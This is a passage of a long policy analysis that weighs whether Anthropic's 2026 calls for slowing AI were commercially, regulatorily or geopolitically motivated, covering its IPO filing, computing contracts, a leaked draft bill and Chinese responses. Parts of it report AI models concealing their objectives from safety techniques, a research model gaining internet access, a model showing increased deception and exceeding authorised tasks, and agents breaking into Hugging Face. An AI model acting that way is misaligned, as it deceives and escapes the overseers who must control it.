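The valuations at the offer price and on 4 December are calculated from the share price. The sale was the largest on record, but it raised about a fifth less than forecast, at a valuation about a quarter lower. The price therefore does not support the idea that the essay pushed it up. Backers were already using a $2 trillion valuation in August, before Amodei published the essay, and the shares went on sale at a lower one. The lower valuation does not show that the essay did harm either, because Anthropic's growth slowed in the same months. The shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December, according to two Fortune articles from that month. Swings that large would hide any effect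 the essay had.

Investors had a more ordinary reason to pay a high price. Stanciuc wrote that the whole valuation depended on an internal forecast of 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion. Karpf wrote that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Both figures are claims about how much work Claude will do for paying customers.

### The computing contracts

The Global Times listed four deals as proof that Anthropic was speeding up:

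- $35 billion with the cloud company Lambda
- $45 billion with Nscale, another supplier of computing power
- about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX
- more than $100 billion to Amazon Web Services over ten years

The Reuters report confirms the Amazon figure and dates the commitment to April. The newspaper cites only "various media reports" for the other three.

The critics understated Anthropic's total commitments. A summary of its October filing on Huxiu puts the agreements with three companies alone at about $114.5 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic amended the filing a week later. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the commitments now came to about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue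 at the third-quarter rate of sales.

Anthropic is clearly expanding. Whether this contradicts the essay depends on what Amodei asked for. His version of pacing allows training to continue, and the company also needs computing power to serve its customers, whose demand had strained its capacity. But the contracts make any real slowdown expensive. Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use of Claude fairly quickly. A company in that position has to keep growing. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic would slow down by itself. It also fits poorly with the idea that talk of a slowdown helps sell the shares, since a buyer who believed the talk would wonder how the company would pay its bills.

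The newspaper also argued that a company that truly believed in slowing down would do so, and noted that Anthropic had not paused. Amodei's answer is that the problem is collective. He wrote that coordination would give developers the time they need "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The argument is coherent, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because the company can keep asking for restraint without giving anything up until its rivals or the government agree. The example of OpenAI is even weaker, since the company released GPT-6 Astra in early September, before Altman had endorsed anything.

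### What Anthropic told its investors

A company selling shares in the United States must first file a registration statement describing its business and the risks it faces. If the AI warnings were meant to help sell shares, they ought to be prominent in that statement.

The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 is long by the standards of other companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, counted about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Mills compared the section with those of other technology companies and found about 69,800 words,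 against 15,600 for Meta. Length alone is not very informative, though, because investors can sue a company for leaving out a serious risk, which gives its lawyers good reason to include everything.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the danger of extinction seriously, had the opposite complaint about the same document. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He thought the company wanted to sound as normal as possible and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He and the journalists used different comparisons. The filing is alarming compared with Meta's but mild compared with the essays of Amodei, who has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If Anthropic had thought fear sold shares, it probably would not have toned down the danger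 in the one document written to sell them. Its caution suggests that its own advisers regarded the subject as a liability. It also means that investors got a calmer account than the public did, which is a fair criticism but a different one from the charge that Anthropic used fear to sell shares.

The filing is more awkward for Amodei on AI that improves AI. In September he wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". According to Mowshowitz, the filing makes it the core of the business plan, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. He concludes that Anthropic will admit the embedded evaluators on its own, but that every other pacing measure has to apply to the whole industry. An executive can consistently want a binding limit for everyone and plan to race until there is one, but "if at all" is still hard to reconcile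 with a business plan that fails without recursive self-improvement.

The November amendment best illustrates how a warning of danger can also signal power. Rijo found a new passage in it where Anthropic told investors it might "imminently" reach "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a term from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for matching safeguards to capabilities. Anthropic listed this as a risk, but an investor could just as well read it as a promise of faster products, and the wording doesn't show which reading the company preferred. The passage does support Amodei's claim that development had sped up, and Anthropic is legally answerable for what the document says.

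### Slower growth, and the reasons Anthropic gave

Zhang predicted that the slowdown story "could reframe any possible softening in revenue growth as 'responsible leadership'". Growth has since softened, so his prediction can be checked. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, to about $17 billion, after growing by 144% in the second. An operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million.

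Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and to $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. It also disclosed that price cuts and discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million. It did not blame safety. Mowshowitz adds that customers disliked several of the Claude models of that period and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. The quarter ended only eighteen days after the essay, so pacing could have had little effect on it.

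In his November sequel, Amodei came closer to what Zhang described. He wrote that "at many points we have given up revenue" or much of the company's lead to stay true to its mission. He was claiming to lead responsibly in the month of the listing, but he was defending Anthropic's strategy over six years, not explaining a disappointing quarter. Anthropic could still use this excuse in later quarters, when growth will probably slow further simply because the company is so large.

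### What the companies did after 12 September

The strongest evidence against the commercial charge is that OpenAI held back its own models. By its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model did not meet company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception than before and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

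Both decisions had commercial drawbacks. Eleven days is a long time in a race measured in months, and an unreleased model earns nothing, even if the news adds to its maker's mystique. Self-interest could also explain both decisions. OpenAI paused after its own containment failed, not after an agreement with anyone. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product and could land its maker in court. Still, a company that wanted only publicity from the danger would not have needed to cancel a release. OpenAI had also suspended some training for two weeks in August, before Amodei's essay, so its caution did not begin with the endorsement.

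Anthropic's record is thinner. It kept its one unconditional promise, which was to embed evaluators in the company, and by November Amodei reported that they had begun work. They can compare what the company does in private with what it tells the public, so they may eventually produce the missing evidence. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had voluntarily taken some first steps towards the rules he was proposing for everyone. He still described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

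Then both companies released new frontier models in November. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than ten weeks after shelving its predecessor. These releases are the critics' best evidence because they came after the calls for restraint. They do not strictly break Amodei's September plan, but no release could, because the plan did not specify a speed. To judge whether the companies slowed down, an outsider would need to know how fast they would otherwise have moved. OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, but outsiders cannot yet check this.

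On 4 December Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than outsiders had typically estimated. A limit based on computing power alone could therefore miss much of the progress it was meant to control. The paper is useful to anyone who wants an enforceable limit, and it appeared two weeks after the listing, too late to help sell those shares. It also cost Anthropic less than delaying a model would have. Measuring progress does not slow it, and the news that Anthropic gets so much out of so little computing power makes the company look good.

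Overall, the conduct fits companies that believe in the danger and will accept moderate losses when their own tests go wrong, but won't give up their place in the race. The evidence would be clearer if Anthropic held back a finished model that had passed its tests, for the sake of pacing, while a competitor sold an equivalent. Internal messages would also help if they showed executives either discussing the warnings as publicity or speaking of the danger more gravely in private. Coxon claimed the latter when he denied that the fear was marketing.

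### A motive does not settle whether the warning is true

Even if the critics could prove that Amodei picked 12 September to help the share sale, OpenAI's agents would still have broken into Hugging Face in July, and METR's investigation of the incident would be just as reliable. The charge of fear marketing concerns a speaker's motive, and someone with a bad motive can still be right. Equally, Hubinger may well sincerely believe his estimate of more than 10% and be badly wrong. Karpf, like Mok, allowed that the concern was genuine while pointing out how much money was involved.

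Motive matters most when readers have little evidence beyond the speaker's word, as with Amodei's forecast of an internet-wide botnet and his claim that AI research has sped up. His company was about to sell $81 billion in shares, so he should not expect people to accept either claim on trust, and they have good reason to demand outside checks. His financial interest lowers the weight of his testimony, but it is not evidence that AI is safe.

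## Would a slowdown and compulsory audits protect the companies that already lead?

Several analysts who spoke to the Global Times in September expected the leading American companies to write the rules for outside audits and newcomers to bear most of the cost. A company can sincerely want safety rules and still prefer rules that suit it best.

### Stigler's theory

The Global Times compared the companies' behaviour to a theory of the Chicago economist George Stigler. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that an industry is usually regulated because it wants to be, and that the rules mainly serve the industry rather than the public. The state can give companies benefits they cannot secure themselves, such as subsidies, fixed prices and protection from new competitors. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed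 any new carrier onto the main long-distance routes since its creation in 1938.

According to Stigler, the public tolerates this because few people have a reason to fight it. A rule that costs each of 100 million customers a dollar a year is worth $100 million a year to the industry. No customer will spend a week opposing it, but the companies will pay lobbyists to defend it.

Stigler recognised that regulation can favour small firms, which often have more influence in politics than in the market. He noted that when the US government handed out quotas for importing oil, small refiners got disproportionately large ones. To show that a rule is regulatory capture, a critic therefore has to show who gains from that particular rule.

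### What an audit costs a large company and a small one

Liu Dian, of Fudan University, argued that established companies could absorb the cost of testing and audits while later entrants would struggle. His argument relies on fixed costs, which are the same for small and large companies. Suppose, hypothetically, that a law required every AI developer to buy a $50 million audit each year. The audit would cost a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, roughly four times Anthropic's third-quarter sales, about 0.07% of its revenue. It would cost a company with revenue of $1.6 billion about 3.1%. If both made a 10% profit before the audit, it would take less than 1% of the larger company's profit and nearly a third of the smaller one's.

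Suppose the same law exempts developers with revenue below $2 billion. The large company still pays 0.07% and the small one pays nothing, so the rule slightly favours the challenger. A capability threshold can have the same effect, because it exempts any developer whose models are too weak to be dangerous, whatever its revenue.

Anthropic's own proposals contain such thresholds. The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* (2025) suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million, so the later version should exempt more companies. Fines would also rise with a company's worldwide revenue, according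 to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

However, the company with $1.6 billion in the example is too big to qualify for Anthropic's revenue exemption. It would avoid the audits only by keeping its models below the computing threshold. A developer that had just passed $500 million would pay 10% of its revenue for the hypothetical audit. Liu's argument therefore fails for small startups but partly holds for mid-sized challengers, which are most likely to threaten the leaders.

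Huxiu (虎嗅网) made a similar complaint in October. It counted only five companies above both thresholds (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) and argued that latecomers would have to buy an absurdly expensive entry ticket. The cost is less of an obstacle than Huxiu suggests, because a company bears it only once it is already earning or spending on a large scale. But the five already have safety teams and reporting systems, while a sixth company would have to build them as it tried to catch up.

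### Would a slowdown freeze the ranking?

Zhang Xiaorong and Wang Peng worried less about costs than about who sets the rules. They thought the leading companies would turn their current advantage into industry rules that would prevent others from overtaking them.

A speed limit could protect the leading companies, depending on whom it binds. Suppose a leader is twelve months of progress ahead of a follower. If both must halve their speed, the follower needs two years instead of one to reach the leader's current position, and by then the leader has moved on. If only the leader slows to half speed, the follower gains half a month of progress on it every month, draws level after two years, and then overtakes it.

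The September essay supports both answers. Amodei asks for limits at frontier companies, so a developer some way behind could continue at full speed. But he also promises the frontier companies that they would not have to give up their commercial advantage. If none of them does, their ranking stays roughly the same, and Karpf had pointed out that Anthropic was in front. Zhang's reading of the proposal is fair on this point.

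OpenAI endorsed the essay within hours, even though Karpf thought it was losing to Anthropic and a trailing company should dislike such a freeze. Altman's support had limits. Three days later, at the Dreamforce conference, he criticised companies that imply they will slow down only if their competitors do, calling that logic dangerous, according to Huxiu. He preferred each company to take responsibility for itself. That position is reasonable on safety grounds, but it also suits a company that does not want a freeze to keep it behind a rival.

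Anthropic has since slowed somewhat on its own by delaying training, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A leader that waits alone gives its followers a chance to catch up, which is the opposite of a freeze, although a short delay would change little.

### The same charge in America

Americans were making this accusation long before the Global Times did. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on X the same month that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying on a massive scale and attempting regulatory capture of the industry. Both men worried that strict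 rules would harm open models, whose developers might be unable to comply because they cannot control what users do with them. Meta, then the best-known American company releasing such models, also had a stake in the argument.

The most persistent critic has been David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) considered this argument convenient for people in the White House who wanted faster development and some of Anthropic's competitors. He thought the concern of Anthropic's leaders was sincere.

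Sacks has wavered about the motive. In March 2026 he said on a podcast that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell chips. But he allowed that the reason might be ideological rather than a wish to keep out competitors, according to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026). He was blunter in September, after Amodei's essay, when he called the proposal regulatory capture and wrote, "Stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic", though "purely" leaves room for some genuine concern.

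Amodei had answered Sacks in August, after Sacks repeated the charge on the same podcast. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) covers the exchange. Its title compares the regulator Sacks feared to the offices that issue American driving licences. Amodei replied that the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies below set levels of revenue or training spending. Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026) summarises his argument that the rules would therefore slow the frontier labs and leave room for smaller rivals. Anthropic's published thresholds support his argument as it applies to small companies.

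### The bill Anthropic wrote

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A bill is a better test of the charge of regulatory capture than an essay because it has to specify whom it binds and who enforces it.

The draft translates the June framework into legal language, and Huxiu assumed that it would reach the same five companies. But in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He objected to the threshold of 10^25 operations, which smaller companies will presumably cross as training gets cheaper. If the framework's second test also applies, however, a startup would also need $500 million in AI revenue or a billion-dollar research budget to be covered, and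 most of Silicon Valley has neither.

Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the companies' models. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. The draft would never let the department set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe.

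The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Huxiu noted that no publicly known AI accident had met these conditions. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge, who would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

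The draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. It would override the main state laws on frontier AI, which are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic had supported all three, as Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June.

Safety advocates were furious because they thought the bill asked too little of Anthropic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the bill might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that a judge deciding whether to block a model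 would have to consider how the order might harm the developer and its users. The draft does not require the judge to consider how leaving the model in use might harm the public.

These weaknesses are almost the opposite of what Liu Dian predicted, because a cheap and undemanding audit does little to keep out newcomers. The draft fits a different form of capture, in which an industry obtains mild rules and uses them to displace stricter ones. The Global Times had also mentioned this motive, citing media reports that AI companies propose regulation partly to avoid tougher government oversight.

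CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found a similar pattern in state bills up to June 2026. Modest bills that mirrored what the industry already did became law, while the strictest failed. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of only the very largest developers. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that the companies did not expect compliance to be onerous. Leading companies evidently find it easier to support rules they can already meet, though this law at least does not burden smaller developers.

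Huxiu suggested that Anthropic had a more specific motive for the clause that restricts other agencies, which was to prevent a repeat of its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance and lethal weapons, and the government had responded by banning the company from its systems and labelling it a national security risk. Anthropic won in court, but the dispute did it serious harm. Hashim also thought Anthropic had written the draft to protect itself from a capricious government. This motive is self-interested, but the clause would protect Anthropic's competitors just as well.

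### Anthropic's reply

At first a spokesperson defended the draft, saying it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A few days later Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, conceded more. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his answer.

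Cimino said the draft had gone to a small number of congressional offices that wanted to see the June framework as a bill, and that it did not contain everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. He said the ideas in the pacing essay were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended a meaningful court test for blocking because the power is open to abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said Anthropic had copied the damage thresholds from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

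Mowshowitz welcomed some of this but rejected the main defence. He argued that if a model might cause irreversible harm, the government has to be able to stop it first and argue about it afterwards. He also thought an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only observer inside it.

The thresholds were copied, which is a reasonable excuse for the numbers, but Cimino's account explains less well why the draft dropped parts of Anthropic's own position. In June Amodei had wanted AI regulated like aircraft, with models tested either by a government agency or by private evaluators whom the government authorised and inspected against set standards. That month Anthropic had also asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The draft did not meet that condition, because it replaced state laws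 and let evaluators certify themselves.

### The bills before Congress

Critics mostly compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. An earlier version was named the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that version the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The override was to last three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

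By December Trahan had revised the bill, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, had also appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None has become law.

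| Text | Checks on developers | Stopping or slowing a model | State laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft, October | Private evaluators who certify themselves | Commerce must persuade a federal judge | Overrides most |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Outside evaluators who must meet standards and hold a licence | Easier to block a model than under Anthropic's draft | Overrides most |
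| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government may block dangerous models | Keeps stronger laws |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations | Approval needed before release of an advanced model | Keeps stronger laws |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government may block models and require limits on capability growth | Keeps stronger laws |

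The MONITOR Act comes closest to the entry controls that Stigler described, because an agency that must approve a product can also keep a newcomer's product off the market. Whether the agency would do so depends on how advanced a model has to be before it needs approval. The SAFE AI Act most resembles Amodei's September plan, with evaluators inside the companies and a possible limit on speed, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic's draft gave the government the least power over entry of all these texts, so it would have been of little use to a company trying to shut out competitors.

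### Rules for leaders and rules against newcomers

Liu Dian's objection is strongest against safety rules that keep new companies out by setting requirements they must meet before they can compete at all, such as obtaining a licence to train any large model. It is weaker against rules that apply only to the most advanced models, because these bind the leading companies first and affect a newcomer only after it catches up.

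Most of Amodei's proposals are of the first kind. Embedded evaluators would go into frontier companies, and Anthropic accepted them before anyone else had to. The speed limit in his November essay is meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, which the leading companies may face but small developers do not yet. In passages of the same essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both positions are tougher on Anthropic than its October draft was.

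The leading companies also disagree with one another about compulsory audits. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic had disagreed with other technology giants over a proposal to make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. If compulsory evaluation protected all the leaders from competition, they would probably have found it easier to agree.

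Two parts of Amodei's programme deserve more suspicion. The first is his comparison with aircraft, which raises doubts about competition. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, partly because certification is expensive. The second is the exemption from antitrust (competition) law that Amodei wants so that the companies can coordinate on safety, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. Companies that jointly decide how fast to improve their products can also spend less on competing with one another, and their customers would wait longer for better models.

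Amodei's November outline would put the speed limit into law, which is safer than a private agreement because the companies would not set the pace themselves. They would still lobby over where Congress set the threshold, and a low threshold combined with an expensive audit would create the barrier that Liu Dian described.

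## Was the proposal meant to hold China back?

Amodei openly wants to slow China down. He wrote in September that his measures against China, if carried out well, would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. The Global Times quoted the sentence on 14 September, and no other Chinese accusation has such direct support in his own words. His reason is still disputed, as is whether anyone can fairly hold a rival back while asking it to slow down.

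### Why Amodei wants the United States to lead

Anthropic makes the case most fully in *2028* (2026), the May policy paper that Science and Technology Daily compared to a lobbying document. Its political argument is that repression has always needed many people to carry it out, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. Anthropic points to facial recognition and communications surveillance in Xinjiang as a sign of what the Chinese Communist Party would do with better systems. It also expects that a government could turn a new AI capability into a military one within weeks.

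The safety argument is that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. Anthropic thought Washington could still secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would relieve the pressure. It also considers Chinese labs less careful. Only three of the top 13 Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. R1-0528 dates from 2025, so these results are a poor guide to Chinese models now.

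A lead over China allows American companies to be cautious, but it doesn't make them cautious. The United States has been ahead for years, and its companies have used the time to race each other, as Coxon complained when he resigned. In May Anthropic recommended tighter chip controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies, and it called 2026 a "breakaway opportunity for American AI". Only Amodei's later proposal, which would place limits on the American companies, would use the lead for safety.

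A large American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard points out that while Americans regard it as a safety margin, Beijing might think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent.

### Asking a country short of chips to slow down

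Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic"), quotes Kwan Yee Ng, an analyst at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. Ng told her that from a Chinese perspective it looks hypocritical for Amodei to suggest that China slow down at the frontier. China already feels held back by the export controls he supports. Ng's organisation wants people to take AI safety seriously, so her comment does not reflect hostility to the subject. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has reportedly made the related point that Chinese listeners take American safety talk as geopolitics.

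Xiang Ligang, the telecoms observer, went further and called the position contradictory because Amodei wants both containment and cooperation. The two can coexist, since governments often keep sanctions in place while they negotiate and can offer to lift them as part of a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of throttling Chinese AI as leverage to get a mutual one.

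Amodei's summary of his three steps includes no such trade. Anthropic wrote in May that a lead was a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting "favorable terms with authoritarian states", and that talks on safety would go best while the American advantage was large. This is close to what the Global Times called a "Cold War playbook" of widening the gap before holding talks. Anthropic had published this sequence four months before the newspaper presented it as a hidden design.

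It also gives Beijing little reason to agree. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, where export controls and American blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main grievance. Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate on AI but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Several argued that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, since labs short of it are more likely to skimp on testing.

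This argument has some merit, because thorough testing takes a lot of computing. But the same visitors found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as complying with rules, and that loss of control is rarely one of their priorities. These labs would probably use most of any extra chips for training and serving customers.

The controls do hurt Chinese labs. Engineers at the conference put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and the labs still train their frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia hardware that they reach through partners abroad. According to Stan, Amodei asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. These measures would target the main way Chinese labs still keep up.

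### Liu Shengyu's post

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, a DeepSeek researcher named Liu Shengyu (刘胜与) published a long post on his personal WeChat blog. He had just helped release the company's V4.1-Flash model. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, translates much of the post.

Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI calculations run quickly on a chip, and he loves the work. He expects AI to write them as well as he does within six months to a year, after which he expects to earn his living by supervising AI agents. He keeps going because he reasons that if he slacked off or even sabotaged the training, other companies' models would end his career anyway. He writes that "when everyone is this fixated on destroying themselves," he has no choice but to join the arms race.

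Liu then turns to who will own the result. He thinks society may move towards one of two extremes, communism or *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game set in a city ruled by corporations. Under communism, as he uses the word, AI raises productivity enormously and everyone lives better. He stops the description there, remarking that the censors might not pass any more of it. In the other future, a few technology companies hold most of the resources, a tiny minority uses the most advanced AI, and everyone else has only weak versions.

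Liu then asks readers to guess which future would follow if Anthropic controlled the world's most advanced AI forever. He believes developers should supply the most capable AI to everyone, openly and cheaply, and he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do so. He writes that, "to put it dramatically", Anthropic's control of the best AI would be as grave as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies". He says this is why he joined DeepSeek and has stayed there.

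The post spread quickly. Huxiu, 36Kr and the state-owned Yicai covered it sympathetically, and it was still online five days later. DeepSeek did not comment in support of Liu, but according to Zhang it did not ask him to remove the post either. Most comments on the blog and on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, social platforms where Chinese technologists gather, agreed with Liu. Some praised DeepSeek's "inclusive vision" or dismissed Amodei's talk of risk as alarmism, and others called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human". Zhang found the comparison with Hitler abhorrent, but thought Liu probably considered it a fair answer to Amodei's sweeping accusations against the Chinese system.

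Liu believes that AI will soon surpass people at difficult work, and he fears that the wrong company will own it. He does not accuse anyone of fear marketing. He reasons much as Amodei does about the Chinese Communist Party. Each thinks that one particular rival would do terrible things with the most powerful AI, and concludes that his own side must not fall behind. Fear of a German bomb drove the Allied bomb project in the same way, so the comparison also justifies Liu's own part in the race. His complaint that no single person can leave the race is very close to Amodei's argument for coordination.

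Some Americans share Liu's worry about Anthropic's power. Karpf proposed taking Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to concentrate technology and wealth in Anthropic. The weak point in Liu's version is that neither of his futures includes the state. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. A government that controlled the best AI could concentrate power at least as much as a company could, but a Chinese engineer already mindful of the censors cannot easily write about that.

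### Does Amodei believe what he says about China?

Zhang attributes the hostility to differences in how Americans and Chinese explain political behaviour. She describes Amodei's views as simple. He prefers democracy to authoritarian rule and thinks AI could multiply a country's power, so he wants democracies to dominate the technology. A Chinese acquaintance who reads machine-learning papers and works closely with researchers could hardly believe there was nothing more to it when she told him this at a conference in Seoul. Political analysts in Beijing, she writes, look at balance sheets and opinion polls and search for a coordinated plot against China, a habit she traces to the Maoist decades. In her view, they often miss both the sincerity of American convictions and the quarrels between Americans.

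Some of the Chinese articles fit her description, since they looked for Anthropic's motives in its prices and its share offering. But plenty of Americans with no Maoist education, including David Sacks and Yann LeCun, also look for hidden interests, and they have had good reason to. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Donald Trump that America must win the "AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen used the threat of Chinese domination in an essay against AI safety regulation. After such examples, a reader in Beijing could wonder about Amodei's motives without having been raised to suspect conspiracies.

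Zhang's account of Amodei can be tested against cases where Amodei's convictions conflicted with his company's interests. Since September 2025, Anthropic has turned away paying customers by refusing to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from China or other restricted countries. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the US Senate, said that no other frontier company had gone so far. Amodei also called for an end to sales of powerful chips to China the morning after it was reported that Nvidia, which makes such chips, might invest in Anthropic.

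The most informative case came in July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. A ban would have removed Anthropic's cheapest competitors from its home market. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that "protectionist bans" would not address his most serious security concerns. By then, dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, had publicly opposed such curbs, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, so the denial was also good for its reputation. In the same post he asked for other policies to slow China's AI, as *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reported. Still, someone who cared only about competition would probably have stayed silent and let the ban go ahead.

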